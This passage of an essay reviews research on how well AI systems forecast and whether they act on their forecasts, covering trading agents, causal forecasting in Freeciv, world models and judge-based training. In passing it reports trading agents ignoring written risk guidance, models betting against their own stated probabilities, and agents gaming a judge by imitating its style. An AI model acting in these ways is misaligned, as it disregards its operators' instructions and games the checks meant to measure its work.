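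The researchers then fine-tuned the models, training them further on sample answers. Each sample combined the model's own earlier probability with the action that followed from it. The samples never included what had really happened, so the models could learn from them only how to choose an action based on a forecast, not how to forecast better.

How far the lesson carried over depended on what was new:

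| | New subject | New way of describing the payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing in line with the stated probability | Error within 3 percentage points of familiar subjects for five of the six models, and lower for the sixth | Error of 16 to 43 percent when training had left out that whole type of description |
| Keeping the probability steady | Drift two to three times as large | Drift at most 2 percentage points larger |

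These results are for models trained to give short answers. Models trained to write out the calculation did even better on familiar descriptions, where the three strongest erred less than 2 percent of the time. But on unfamiliar types of description, three of the models did worse than they had before training, when they also reasoned in writing. They had apparently learned to do the calculation but did not always recognise the same problem in different words.

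Training also made five of the six models at least 93 percent accurate at recognising missing costs, and the smallest Gemma 85 percent accurate. But these models misjudged 12 to 27 percent of the cases where nothing was missing. Yamin and colleagues addressed this by combining two models. One checks whether all the costs are there and passes complete cases to the other, which is trained only to decide. The pair handled 88 to 99 percent of all cases correctly for five of the six models.

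The error rates probably don't apply to the best agents, because the models were small and the researchers turned off Qwen's built-in reasoning mode. Citing other evaluations, they describe the most capable models available as imperfect but fairly coherent decision-makers. The experiment is more useful as evidence that a model can have a forecast without being able to use it, and that developers can teach the use of forecasts separately.

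A short calculation gives an idea of what such errors cost. Suppose a decision-maker picks the worse option a fraction $e$ of the time, whatever the case. The expected costs of the two options always add up to $(1-p)\,c_{FP}+p\,c_{FN}$, and splitting a calibrated forecast doesn't change the average of this sum. It follows that

$$\text{value of the better forecast}=(1-2e)\times\text{its value to an ideal decision-maker}.$$

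An error rate of 25% cuts the saving from 133 to 67 per student, and an error rate of 50% eliminates it. Real errors may do less harm than this if they cluster in close cases, where the wrong option costs little more than the right one. The formula also implies that teaching a system to follow its own forecasts makes every later improvement in forecasting more valuable, and vice versa.

Larger models have shown the same fault. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked each model for the probabilities of real future events from the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed it the market's probability and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. A model that gives an event 60 percent should bet on it when the market gives 40 percent. Each model bet on the side favoured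 by its own probability at most 79 percent of the time, and the GPT models often placed most of their bets on the other side.

The models could mostly work out which side to bet on. When the event was a fair coin toss, six of the seven always chose correctly. Seeing the market's probability can justify a smaller bet, because the market is evidence too and a model might reasonably move its own estimate towards the market's. That move would not normally justify betting on the other side.

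Pal and colleagues also gave the models trivia questions and a reliable search tool, to use only when unsure. The models used it somewhat more when their confidence was low, but the link was often weak. In another test, when a user challenged their answers, models sometimes gave up ones they were confident in and defended ones they doubted. Across all the tests, the correlation between a model's calibration and how consistently it acted on its confidence averaged 0.17. The correlation with its performance on the task was higher, at 0.51. These figures are rough because they cover only seven models, and newer models may behave better. Still, they give little reason to expect that work on calibration alone would fix the models' choices.

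### Good forecasts and bad trades

Prediction markets let researchers measure the same gap in money. A contract pays a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents serves as the market's forecast of a 40% chance. In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed decisions from an AI agent that had traded on the market Polymarket. They kept the forecasts and prices fixed and changed only the rule for turning a forecast into a trade.

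| Trading rule | Trades | Return on money staked |
|---|---|---|
| Stake $10 whenever the forecast is above the price | 58 | −10.7% |
| Make the same trades, with stakes proportional to the gap | 58 | −55.5% |
| Stake $10 only if the gap is more than five points | 48 | −9.3% |
| Stake $10 after filtering out stale data, low confidence and other risks | 42 | −4.7% |
| Apply the same filters, with stakes from a cautious betting formula | 42 | +15.9% |

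Staking more where the forecast differs most from the price sounds sensible, and it was by far the worst rule. A big gap can mean that the market has missed something, but it can also mean that the model has, and the rule put the most money on the model's most confident mistakes. The formula in the last row is a quarter of the "Kelly" stake, which maximises long-run growth when the probability is known:

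$$\text{stake}=\frac14\cdot\frac{p-q}{1-q}\cdot W,$$

where $p$ is the forecast, $q$ the price and $W$ the money available. With a forecast of 60 percent, a price of 40 cents and $1,000, the stake is about $83. Betting only a quarter of the full amount allows for the chance that $p$ is wrong.

The profit came to $131 from 42 trades, so a little luck could explain it. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 that always forecasting 50 percent would have scored. Even those that survived the filters scored 0.258. The replay is therefore less convincing as evidence that a good rule can make poor forecasts profitable than as evidence that a bad rule can make them much more expensive.

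Wang and colleagues also describe a study called *The Losing Winner*, in which training an agent to predict a market more accurately reduced its returns. The most accurate version lost 14.8 percent. In another project, Prediction Arena, six frontier models each traded $10,000 on the exchange Kalshi for 57 days, and all six lost between 16 and 31 percent of their money. They often ignored written guidance about risk and were constrained only by the limits that the developers had put into code.

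However, a trader can lose money in a market without deciding badly. To profit, a trader has to beat the market's own forecast by enough to cover fees. Someone who copied the price exactly would be as accurate as the market but would never make a profit. Yang, Mahns and colleagues therefore score models separately on accuracy, calibration and market return in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025). Xu, Tang and colleagues note in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) that the M6 forecasting competition also highlighted the difference between predictive skill and profitable decisions.

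Market prices are very hard to beat. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) looked at 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, a test that gives them the market price for some of its questions, and found none that reliably improved on that price after allowing for the number of comparisons. A college, by contrast, gains from any forecast that beats its staff's guesses, even if every other college has the same forecast. The frontier traders' losses are therefore little evidence of how well the same models would choose which students to support, and the comparison of rules under fixed forecasts is more relevant.

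### How good AI forecasts are now

On standard questions, such as whether a party will win an election, AI systems now match the best human forecasters. ForecastBench compares them with "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. One, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. These questions often concern one-off events, so past data help less.

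Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports forecasting scores from the autumn. A forecaster who always says 50 percent gets 50 points, and a perfect one gets 100. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and language models with no special tuning just over 61, all well below a perfect score.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from 2024, so the AI systems are being compared with forecasts people made two years ago. The institute adjusts for question difficulty, but it acknowledges that the adjustment gets less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn of 2026.

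Live contests avoid this problem. In August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Summer Metaculus Cup, including first, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). A year earlier, de Neufville, a forecaster who works with one of the AI forecasting companies, had thought the best language models couldn't compete. By November, Alexander (2026) had written in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, with general-purpose models about six months behind the specialised systems.

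De Neufville thinks the harder problem may now be how to use the forecasts. People can rarely decide what to do from the probability of one outcome alone. They also need to know why the outcome is likely and what would make it less likely.

### From what will happen to what an action would change

A standard forecast estimates $P(Y)$, the chance of some outcome. A conditional forecast estimates $P(Y\mid X)$, the chance of the outcome in cases where $X$ happens. Making a choice requires a causal forecast, $P(Y\mid \mathrm{do}(X))$, the chance of the outcome if someone makes $X$ happen. These three probabilities can differ greatly.

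Suppose the college has 100 high-risk students and 100 low-risk ones, and it has mostly supported the students who seemed to need it.

| | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 90 students, 45% leave | 10 students, 60% leave |
| Low risk | 10 students, 5% leave | 90 students, 10% leave |
| All students | 41% leave | 15% leave |

A perfectly accurate conditional forecaster would report that 41 percent of supported students leave, compared with 15 percent of unsupported students. Yet support helps both groups. Overall, 25 percent of students would leave if the college supported everybody, compared with 35 percent if it supported nobody. Someone who mistook the conditional forecast for a causal one would abolish a programme that helps students stay.

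The threshold rule hides this problem because its costs are set as if support prevents the loss. Suppose instead that support costs 100 whether or not it works, and that each dropout costs 1,000. Then the college should support a student only if support lowers the student's chance of leaving by more than 10 percentage points. Support lowers that chance by 15 points for high-risk students and 5 points for low-risk students, so only the high-risk students qualify. A student with a 70 percent risk that support can't change should not get it, however accurate the forecast is.

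Alexander illustrates the same problem with elections. The economy may do worse in cases where the Democrats win, but that could be because a bad economy helped them win. A forecast conditional on their victory therefore doesn't show how voting for them would affect the economy. Prediction markets can't easily settle the causal question because they pay out only on events that people can observe.

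AI systems were not good even at conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about late 2025. According to Alexander, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully understand what a condition was. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and were preparing a new test. They thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person.

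They also suggested turning conditional forecasts into causal ones by holding the other relevant facts fixed. In the table above, comparing supported and unsupported students within each risk group gives the right answer. With ten such yes-or-no facts there are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ combinations, too many for a human panel but manageable for an AI. The method works only if the list includes the facts that matter, and Alexander knew of no studies of how well it performs.

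### Replaying a simulated world

A causal forecast is hard to score because nobody can make one choice, such as supporting a student, see what happens and then go back to try the alternative. Researchers have therefore turned to Freeciv, a strategy game in which several civilisations build cities, trade and fight. They can save a game, change one thing and run it again.

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) stop a game at turn 60, give forecasters a written report on the state of the game world, and ask them about later turns, up to turn 270. For causal questions, the researchers copy the saved game, make a change, play it forward and score the forecasts against the result. In a pilot, they either switched one civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold. All nine models forecast the altered games better, on average, when told about the change. The accuracy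 of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 barely moved when the stated condition changed nothing, so its improvement, at least, wasn't simply a response to the word "if".

So the models had some sense of cause and effect. Lee and colleagues present the pilot as a demonstration, and they caution that results against the game's simple, rule-following opponents may not carry over to dealing with people. They also cite a companion analysis, *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), in which models underestimated the risk of bad outcomes over the longest horizons. When models estimated the treasury level that a civilisation had only a 10 percent chance of falling below, about half of the outcomes at those horizons fell below it.

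A larger test came in October. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, used 475 Freeciv worlds and eleven models. They compared each altered game with an unaltered copy, and added "placebo" changes that should have had little effect. This let them check whether a model knew the direction of an effect and also its size. They measured size with a score called capture,

$$C=1-\frac{\sum|\hat d-d|}{\sum|d|},$$

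where $d$ is the real effect and $\hat d$ the predicted one. Exact predictions score 1, and predicting no effect every time scores 0. If support lowers a student's risk by 10 points and a model predicts 25, it has the right direction and a capture of $1-15/10=-0.5$.

Ten of the eleven models predicted directions better than chance in the main setting. But all eleven had negative capture there, so their estimates of size were worse than assuming nothing would change. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored −0.08, and nine were below −0.3. The models overreacted, and placebos moved their forecasts about as much as real changes did. A positive score was possible, since a system with a manual of the game's rules and regularities reached +0.13 from the same observations.

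Skill at ordinary forecasting was a poor guide to how well a model predicted the direction of a change's effects. GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven models at forecasting quantities such as a civilisation's size or wealth, but it was among the weaker ones at predicting whether a change would raise or lower them. A model can often forecast accurately by extending trends, but this helps less with judging actions, which are often meant to break a trend.

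Li and colleagues also tested whether better forecasters improve decisions. They kept one model as the player and had it revise its plans with advice from each of four advisors in turn, one of them a copy of itself. They then played each plan forward for 20 turns, four times. Compared with plans the player had revised alone, advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised the score by 1.40 points, advice from Opus 5 by 1.28, and advice from the copy by 0.19. Advice from Kimi K3 lowered the score by 0.66, even though Kimi was the best of the four at ordinary forecasting.

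In one game, the player mistook a conditional chance of losing a city for a certainty. Opus corrected this and had the player spend its remaining gold on a single well-placed defender, which saved two cities. In another game, Sol recommended higher taxes and less research to pay for defences against an attack that never came.

The ranking counts against the simple idea that the best forecaster will be the best adviser, but four advisers are too few to establish which skills matter. Li and colleagues credit both the ability to infer hidden facts, such as how aggressive a rival is, and the ability to predict the effects of actions. The results fit the first explanation well but the second less well, because Sol's overall score for predicting effects was lower than Kimi's.

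### Who turns the forecast into a choice

An advisor can stop at the forecast. If it gives the dean an accurate 30 percent and the dean knows the costs, the dean can apply the threshold, even if the advisor might have contradicted itself when asked to choose. An agent must also choose, which takes a skill that better forecasting doesn't supply. Better forecasting alone could therefore help advised people more than agents, as long as the people choose more reliably. The factor of $1-2e$ applies to a dean who ignores the arithmetic as well as to a model.

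This advantage is easily lost where payoffs are simple. Both the dean and the agent's developer can put the threshold in a spreadsheet. Wang and colleagues had fixed code choose the stakes instead of the language model, and Yamin and colleagues showed with their two-model system that a separately trained component can do the same job. Frontier models are already fairly coherent, so a developer whose agent makes thousands of similar decisions with known payoffs has little left to fix. The advantage should last longer where nobody can write down the payoffs in advance, or where each choice depends on many later ones.

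Causal forecasting doesn't favour advisors in this way, because a person who makes the choice still needs it. If an advisor overestimates what support can achieve, the dean wastes as much money as an agent would, unless the dean knows better from experience. An agent also needs causal forecasts at every step, since each plan depends on a prediction of what its actions will change. Better causal forecasting is probably among the most useful forecasting improvements that people could fund to help institutions decide, and also among the easiest for an agent to use.

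## Does training for judgment carry over to acting?

If the college's forecaster got much better at predicting what support would do for each student, an agent that looks after students could benefit in three ways.

The agent could call the forecaster while it plans, as a phone app calls a weather service. The forecaster and the agent could also be a single model, so that training it to forecast changes the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that determine its actions. Or developers could use the forecaster as a judge while they train the agent. The agent drafts an email, the judge estimates how much the email would raise the student's chance of staying, and training makes emails with high estimates more likely.

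Better judgment can improve an agent's actions by one of these routes but not another. Calling a forecaster takes no retraining, but the agent has to decide when to call it and how to use its forecasts. A model that forecasts and acts with the same weights doesn't need a separate forecaster, but practice at forecasting may improve only the probabilities it writes. A judge is useful in training if it can recognise a good step more reliably than the agent can choose one, and the agent doesn't need the judge after training.

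### Why good agents must be able to predict

There is a mathematical reason to expect some link between acting and predicting. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can recover that model without looking inside the agent.

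The theorem applies to a simplified environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can always see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. The chance $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ never changes. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, then returning to the charger. It can also be a choice between several such sequences. Its depth $n$ is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

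In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose it can send as many reminders as it likes, and each has a 30 percent chance of getting a reply. Its goal is to send 100 reminders and get either at most $r$ replies or more than $r$, and its first action must show which outcome it is aiming for. If $r$ is 10, a competent agent aims for more than 10 replies, and if $r$ is 60, it aims for at most 60. A perfect agent switches when $r$ goes from 29 to 30, because the chance of getting at most 29 replies is 46 percent and the chance of getting at most 30 is 55 percent. Someone who raises $r$ one step at a time and sees where the agent switches can therefore learn that about 30 percent of reminders get a reply.

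Repeating this for every state and action gives a complete world model. An imperfect agent may switch in slightly the wrong place, so the estimate $\hat P$ has an error, but the error has a limit:

$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,\bigl(1-P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a true chance of 30 percent and $\delta=0.1$, the estimate could be off by as much as 22 percentage points if the agent can only handle goals of depth 11, but by no more than 7 points if it can handle depth 101. So an agent that reliably completes long tasks must have a fairly accurate world model, even if nobody trained it to predict anything.

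*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can only partly see. A randomising agent's choices reveal less, so the model recovered from them is less accurate. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) objects that no agent can be good at every goal in a large enough world. A real agent is good at some things and bad at others, and needs an accurate model only of the parts of the world where it performs well.

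The theorem shows that an agent that acts well must be able to predict, but it doesn't establish the converse. In principle, an accurate world model contains enough information to work out a good plan for any well-defined goal. Working out the plan can still be hard even when every prediction is exact, as Yudkowsky's example of the Rubik's Cube shows. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent could learn a good world model and still fail through errors in planning.

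They also prove that an agent that cares only about what happens immediately after its next action needs no world model. To get a reply today, for example, it has to know which message is most likely to get one, but not how likely. This fits the fungibility argument, since the agents people worry about pursue longer-term goals.

The theorem supports a limited form of fungibility. An agent's world model limits how well it can pursue long goals, so better prediction should help an agent that has reached that limit, but it won't help one that already predicts well and plans badly. The theorem also suggests that training agents to act can improve judgment. If capable agents contain world models, companies that build agents are also producing predictors, which advisors could use if someone extracted them. Richens and colleagues tried extracting world models from agents in an artificial environment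 with 20 states and five actions. The model they recovered became more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer goals, even though every agent they tested failed completely at some goals.

A recovered model might still be a poor advisor on rare disasters. If a reminder has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a formal complaint, the same formula at depth 101 allows an error of about 15 in 10,000, or 15 times the true probability. The agent can do well at its goals without knowing about complaints, but the dean might care a lot about them.

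### Giving an agent a forecaster to call

The simplest experiment gives an agent access to accurate predictions and changes nothing else. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, using nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families that handle images and text. The agents had to cross a frozen lake without falling in, find their way around a building, move objects with a robot arm, or push boxes into place in the puzzle game Sokoban. Before acting, they could try any action in a copy of the environment and see the result.

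Most of the models did worse on average with the simulator than without it, though the GPT-5 family did not. Some used it in fewer than 1 percent of cases, and agents misused about 15 percent of its predictions. Within the GPT family, the larger models used the simulator less, apparently because they relied more on their own reasoning. Qian and colleagues attribute the failures to trouble deciding when to simulate, interpreting the result and fitting it into a plan. Models that bet against their own forecasts show a similar gap between belief and choice. The models tested with the simulator are no longer the newest, and the GPT-5 family's results suggest that the problem may shrink as models improve.

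Developers can also get around it by having a program request the judgments. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as cleaning a plate and putting it in a cabinet. At each step, a small language model proposed four actions, and a world model predicted what the agent would see after each one. A "critic" network then scored each predicted result by estimating the chance of eventually finishing the task, and the program carried out the action with the highest score.

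| How the program chose among the four proposals | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The most common proposal | 56.9% |
| Best result according to an untrained world model | 61.7% |
| Best result according to a trained world model | 66.4% |
| Best result according to a copy of the game | 70.4% |

Neither the model that proposed the actions nor the critic changed, so the differences among the last three rows come from the quality of the predictions. Better predictions led to more finished tasks, which is a clear demonstration of reuse.

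Poor forecasts can be worse than none. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*. A fixed agent chose the same action as a skilled teacher more often when it saw perfect predictions, but less often when it saw noisy ones. Their system records what followed earlier actions, writes rules from its mistakes, and shows the agent a prediction only when the world model is confident enough. Agents completed more tasks with this system than with rival world models. So calibration matters to an agent as well as to a dean, because it shows which forecasts to ignore.

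However, all these predictions concern the immediate results of small actions, such as what is in the fridge after someone opens it. Few institutions would pay an advisor for such predictions. The experiments show that agents can use forecasts of the consequences of their own actions, but they don't test whether a forecaster trained on elections and treaties would help an agent with household tasks or any other task.

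### Training one model to predict and to act

When an agent learns by trial and error, the environment responds to each action. Ordinary reinforcement learning mostly uses these responses as context for the next action and learns from the final reward. In *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) also train the agent to predict each response. The same weights learn both tasks from the same experience, and the finished agent acts without making explicit predictions.

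Their method, PaW, concentrates on steps where the model was unsure, since it learns little from the results of routine actions. PaW also gives less weight to unpredictable words, such as random product codes. Adding it to a standard training method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate from 70.0 to 77.9 percent on ALFWorld and from 60.6 to 68.6 percent on WebShop, a simulated online shop. A 7-billion-parameter model gained 3 and 4 points. On questions answered by searching for information, a 3-billion-parameter model gained only about 1 point.

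These gains show that learning to predict can improve acting through shared weights, but they aren't reliable. When Gao and colleagues retested PaW, it greatly improved performance on ALFWorld. On ScienceWorld, a harder text game in which agents do elementary science experiments, the single run they report reached 35.6 percent, compared with 39.3 percent for ordinary training. They point out that an agent can't learn from a prediction alone whether success has become more likely. A message that a mug is now hot, for example, matters only if the task requires a hot mug.

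A model can also easily learn to sound as if it is looking ahead. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained agents on examples in which the agent, before acting, describes what is likely to happen and how likely its plan is to work. The agents learned to write such passages, but their predictions were poorly grounded and sometimes misleading. Zhang and colleagues call this the "format-capability gap" and argue that it arises because fine-tuning is good at eliciting abilities a model already has but bad at adding new ones.

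Their solution adds an earlier stage of training. They take a large set of records of agents at work and, at random points, insert a summary of what happened next and an estimate of the chance of success. The model has to produce this summary from what came before, which forces it to learn how such tasks tend to unfold. Fine-tuning then teaches it the format, and reinforcement learning improves both its predictions and its actions. On search and mathematics tasks, a 2-billion-parameter model trained this way did better than models trained by other methods.

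The format-capability gap both weakens and supports the fungibility argument. A developer can't get a better agent just by training it to imitate a good advisor's memos. But an advisor trained this way would have the same problem, since it may give the dean a fluent account of consequences it can't predict.

### Does practice at forecasting the news help?

Predicting the response to an action is close to acting, so we would learn more about the tools that Qureshi and Forethought want if training models to forecast world events also made them better agents. Several groups have used reinforcement learning to train models to forecast such events.

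Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, gave a model questions from Polymarket and news headlines from before the answers were known. Its reward was the negative Brier score, so a forecast of 70 percent received −0.09 if the event happened and −0.49 if it didn't. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used other models to generate about 52,000 questions from news articles, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine. Their model had to give an answer and a confidence level. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, let the model search for its own evidence, but restricted the searches to what people could have known at the time.

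| Study | Size of model | Result in forecasting | What else the tests covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | 14 billion parameters | Brier score improved from 0.215 to 0.190 when seven forecasts were combined; the market scored 0.151 | Simulated bets placed by a fixed rule |
| Chandak and colleagues | 8 billion | Competitive with much larger models | Calibration on factual and scientific questions |
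| Afifi and colleagues | 35 billion, of which 3 billion are active at a time | Calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128 | How the model used its search tools |

None of these tests measures whether the model became better at getting things done. The simulated bets come closest, but a formula determined them, so they measure the value of the forecasts rather than the model's trading skill.

The best evidence of transfer comes from Chandak and colleagues, whose forecasting training improved calibration on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, and on two sets of difficult exam questions, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Better calibration could help an agent decide when to look something up, provided that it acts on its uncertainty. But transfer was surprisingly weak even between some kinds of forecasting question. Training only on questions with open answers, such as who will be the next prime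 minister, didn't improve the model's forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so Chandak and colleagues added 2,000 yes-or-no questions to the final training set. This makes it hard to be confident that forecasting practice would help an agent with a task like running a tutoring programme.

They also found that a reward for calibration can make a model less likely to attempt an answer. Suppose the model thinks its guess has a 10 percent chance of being right. Under their calibration score, stating the guess with 10 percent confidence earns 0.19 if it is right and loses 0.01 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.01. Answering "Unknown" with zero confidence earns 0, so guessing adds almost nothing to the score. A model trained only on this score answered "Unknown" about 40 percent of the time. Adding a point for each correct answer raises the guess's average to 0.11, and with that change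 the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4 percent. An honest "I don't know" is often useful to a dean, but an agent that never tries plans with a low chance of success will miss some good ones.

Conversely, the usual ways of training models to solve problems can damage their forecasts. Rewarding a model only for correctness improves its mathematics, but *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that it can worsen calibration, because a confident mistake receives no larger a penalty than a cautious one. Turtel and colleagues found a related problem with a common training method that rescales the rewards for each question to the same spread, which shrinks the penalty for a confident mistake. With this method, 39 percent of forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many at exactly 0 or 1, compared with 8 percent without the rescaling. These findings slightly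 support Finnveden's view that the methods that help most with understanding differ from those that help most with building.

The model trained by Afifi and colleagues is the most like an agent, since it spends up to ten turns searching, reading pages and checking data before it answers. Training cut its search attempts from 3.8 to 2.25 per question and raised the share of questions it answered from 79 to nearly 100 percent. A reward for forecasting therefore changed how it used tools over several steps, which is a modest kind of transfer. Part of what the model learned was to finish, because leaving a question unanswered earned 0.55, while a forecast of 50 percent would have earned 0.75. Calibration also improved by a similar proportion in a version without searching.

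The final forecasts weren't very good either. The trained model had a Brier score of 0.254, slightly better than the 0.256 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, but answering 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25. The questions were hard, since Afifi and colleagues had left out those that were nearly settled according to the market.

As forecasting systems do more of their own research, training them will involve more practice at acting. In *FutureSim*, a test by Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026), agents read three months of news one day at a time and revise their forecasts of 330 events, making from 500 to more than 4,000 tool calls. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, answering 25 percent of the questions correctly, and scores depended a lot on the software that managed each agent's memory and tools. An agent trained in such an environment would practise searching, keeping notes and changing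 its mind, which supports Gwern's claim that choosing what to observe is part of good inference. But its actions couldn't affect the events, so it would get no practice at changing the world or noticing that an action had gone wrong.

Mathematics is a better test of how far training in one field spreads, because researchers have also tried math-trained models on agent tasks. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models on mathematics, science, coding, following instructions and agent planning. Most of the models that had become good at mathematics did not carry their gains over to other fields. They then trained one 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone by different methods. Reinforcement learning improved it in other fields as well, but training it to imitate worked solutions often made it forget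 general skills.

The forecasting projects also used reinforcement learning, which makes some transfer to agents more likely than if they had used imitation. But mathematics and coding share many features that forecasting an election may lack. The size of this transfer is a guess until someone compares a model's performance on the same agent tasks before and after training on forecasts. The experiment would cost little because the trained models already exist.

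### Using a judge to train the agent

A judge can improve an agent during training even if it is a separate model and is removed afterward. Training an agent on long tasks is difficult because the only reward often comes at the end. If an agent finds a plate, picks it up and puts it away without washing it, the final reward shows that it failed but not which step was wrong. A judge that can detect when success has become more or less likely provides the missing feedback.

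Gao and colleagues turned their world model and critic into such a judge. In a first, small test, they gave an agent no reward for completing tasks. Instead, they trained it at about 8,000 decision points to favor whichever of its proposed actions the judge preferred. Its success rate on ALFWorld rose from 57.1 to 65.3 percent, and it kept the gain when it acted without the judge. When they trained it on its own most common proposals instead, its success rate was 56.9 percent.

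Gao and colleagues found that the judge ordered only 57 percent of pairs of actions correctly, even when it saw their true results. It did much better when it saw a big difference between the two actions, and it was right about 11 of the 12 pairs where one action had always led to success and the other never had. Their full method, WM-PPO, therefore gives the judge more influence on the kinds of comparison where its earlier preferences have matched real outcomes. To check whether they match, the program goes back to an earlier point in some games and plays on with a different action.

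| Training method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.5% | 39.3% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with more practice | 83.1% | 43.8% |
| WM-PPO | 87.5% | 52.9% |

WM-PPO used about as much practice as the method in the first row, except on ScienceWorld, where it used 13 percent more. The second row shows that much of WM-PPO's advantage on ALFWorld was speed, because ordinary training nearly caught up when given about 50 percent more practice. On ScienceWorld, ordinary training stayed well behind. Using the judge also made each round of training take roughly three to four times as much GPU time.

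These are the largest gains of any agent experiment described here, and they come from better judgment about the consequences of actions. But this judge learned from the same agent's experience in the same game. When the researchers stopped updating a world model during training, its predictions and the judge's preferences both got worse as the agent changed. A general-purpose advisor wouldn't automatically be a good judge of an unfamiliar agent's next step.

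An agent can also supply part of the judgment itself. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang and colleagues have the agent state its chance of success, $q$, before it acts, and use that number as an extra reward for the action. On its own this would invite the agent to say 100 percent every time. So the part of training that shapes its predictions uses a different reward,

$$I-(q-I)^2,$$

where $I$ is 1 if the agent eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. An agent that says 80 percent and then fails gets −0.64, whereas one that says 20 percent and fails gets only −0.04. If its true chance of success is 20 percent, saying 20 percent gives the best average. Calibration, which sounds like a virtue of advisors, here becomes a way to train an agent step by step.

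Using AI judges to train agents could matter most for work that is hard to score. Forethought worries that developers of tools for reasoning can't tell whether the tools are improving. An AI judge that could reliably tell a wise decision from a foolish one would solve this problem, but it would also let other developers train agents to pursue their own goals wisely. Today's judges aren't that reliable. Language models that grade work tend to favour their own output, so an agent trained against such a judge would learn to write like it.

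### One general ability?

If judging and acting both depended on one general ability, it would matter little whether a gain came from training for judgment or for acting. The research group Epoch AI looked for such an ability in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), which analyzed many models' scores on many tests. The largest common factor was general: a model that does well on one test tends to do well on the others. The next factor separated models that are good at agent tasks but weaker at mathematics and vision from models with the opposite profile. It was named "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models were typical of the first group.

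The fungibility argument would predict a large general factor, but the factor has another possible explanation. Companies train each new model on more of everything, so the scores would rise together even if training in one field never helped with another. Similarly, if a school improves its teaching of both French and swimming, marks in both will rise even though learning French doesn't help students swim. The remaining factor is a problem for the strongest version of the argument, because it suggests that skill at agent tasks can get ahead of or fall behind skill at mathematics.

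Two models with the same general score could therefore suit different jobs. A college might prefer one for advising its dean and the other for answering students' emails overnight.

### Choosing experiments for an agent to run

Most tests of agents mix judgment with execution because the same model decides what to do and does it. Researchers can separate the two in an AI research project by having different models or people design the experiments and draw the conclusions, while the same coding agent runs every experiment. Differences in the results then come mainly from how well each designer chooses what to try and learns from what happens.

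Suppose the best human expert needed 230 hours of computing to solve a problem this way, and a model needed only 100. That result wouldn't show what made the model better at choosing experiments, so we still wouldn't know whether training for judgment alone would have been enough.

But the coding agent could use the better judgment immediately, without retraining. Human researchers could use the same proposals, but they might reject some good ones and would take longer to carry out the rest. The "no advantage" claim is most likely to hold here, because an experiment in AI research is mostly code and an agent can run it as soon as it has the design. The college's agent would gain much less from equally good advice if that advice were to have a tutor sit down with a student and find out what has gone wrong.

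## Does a better AI judge leave people better advised?

A coding agent runs whatever experiment it receives, but a dean can misunderstand advice, ignore it, or leave out facts the advisor needed. Better AI judgment therefore helps the people it advises only to the extent that it affects their decisions. If judgment were all that mattered, a model that is right ten percentage points more often would make its users right about ten points more often too.

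### Medical advice that got lost

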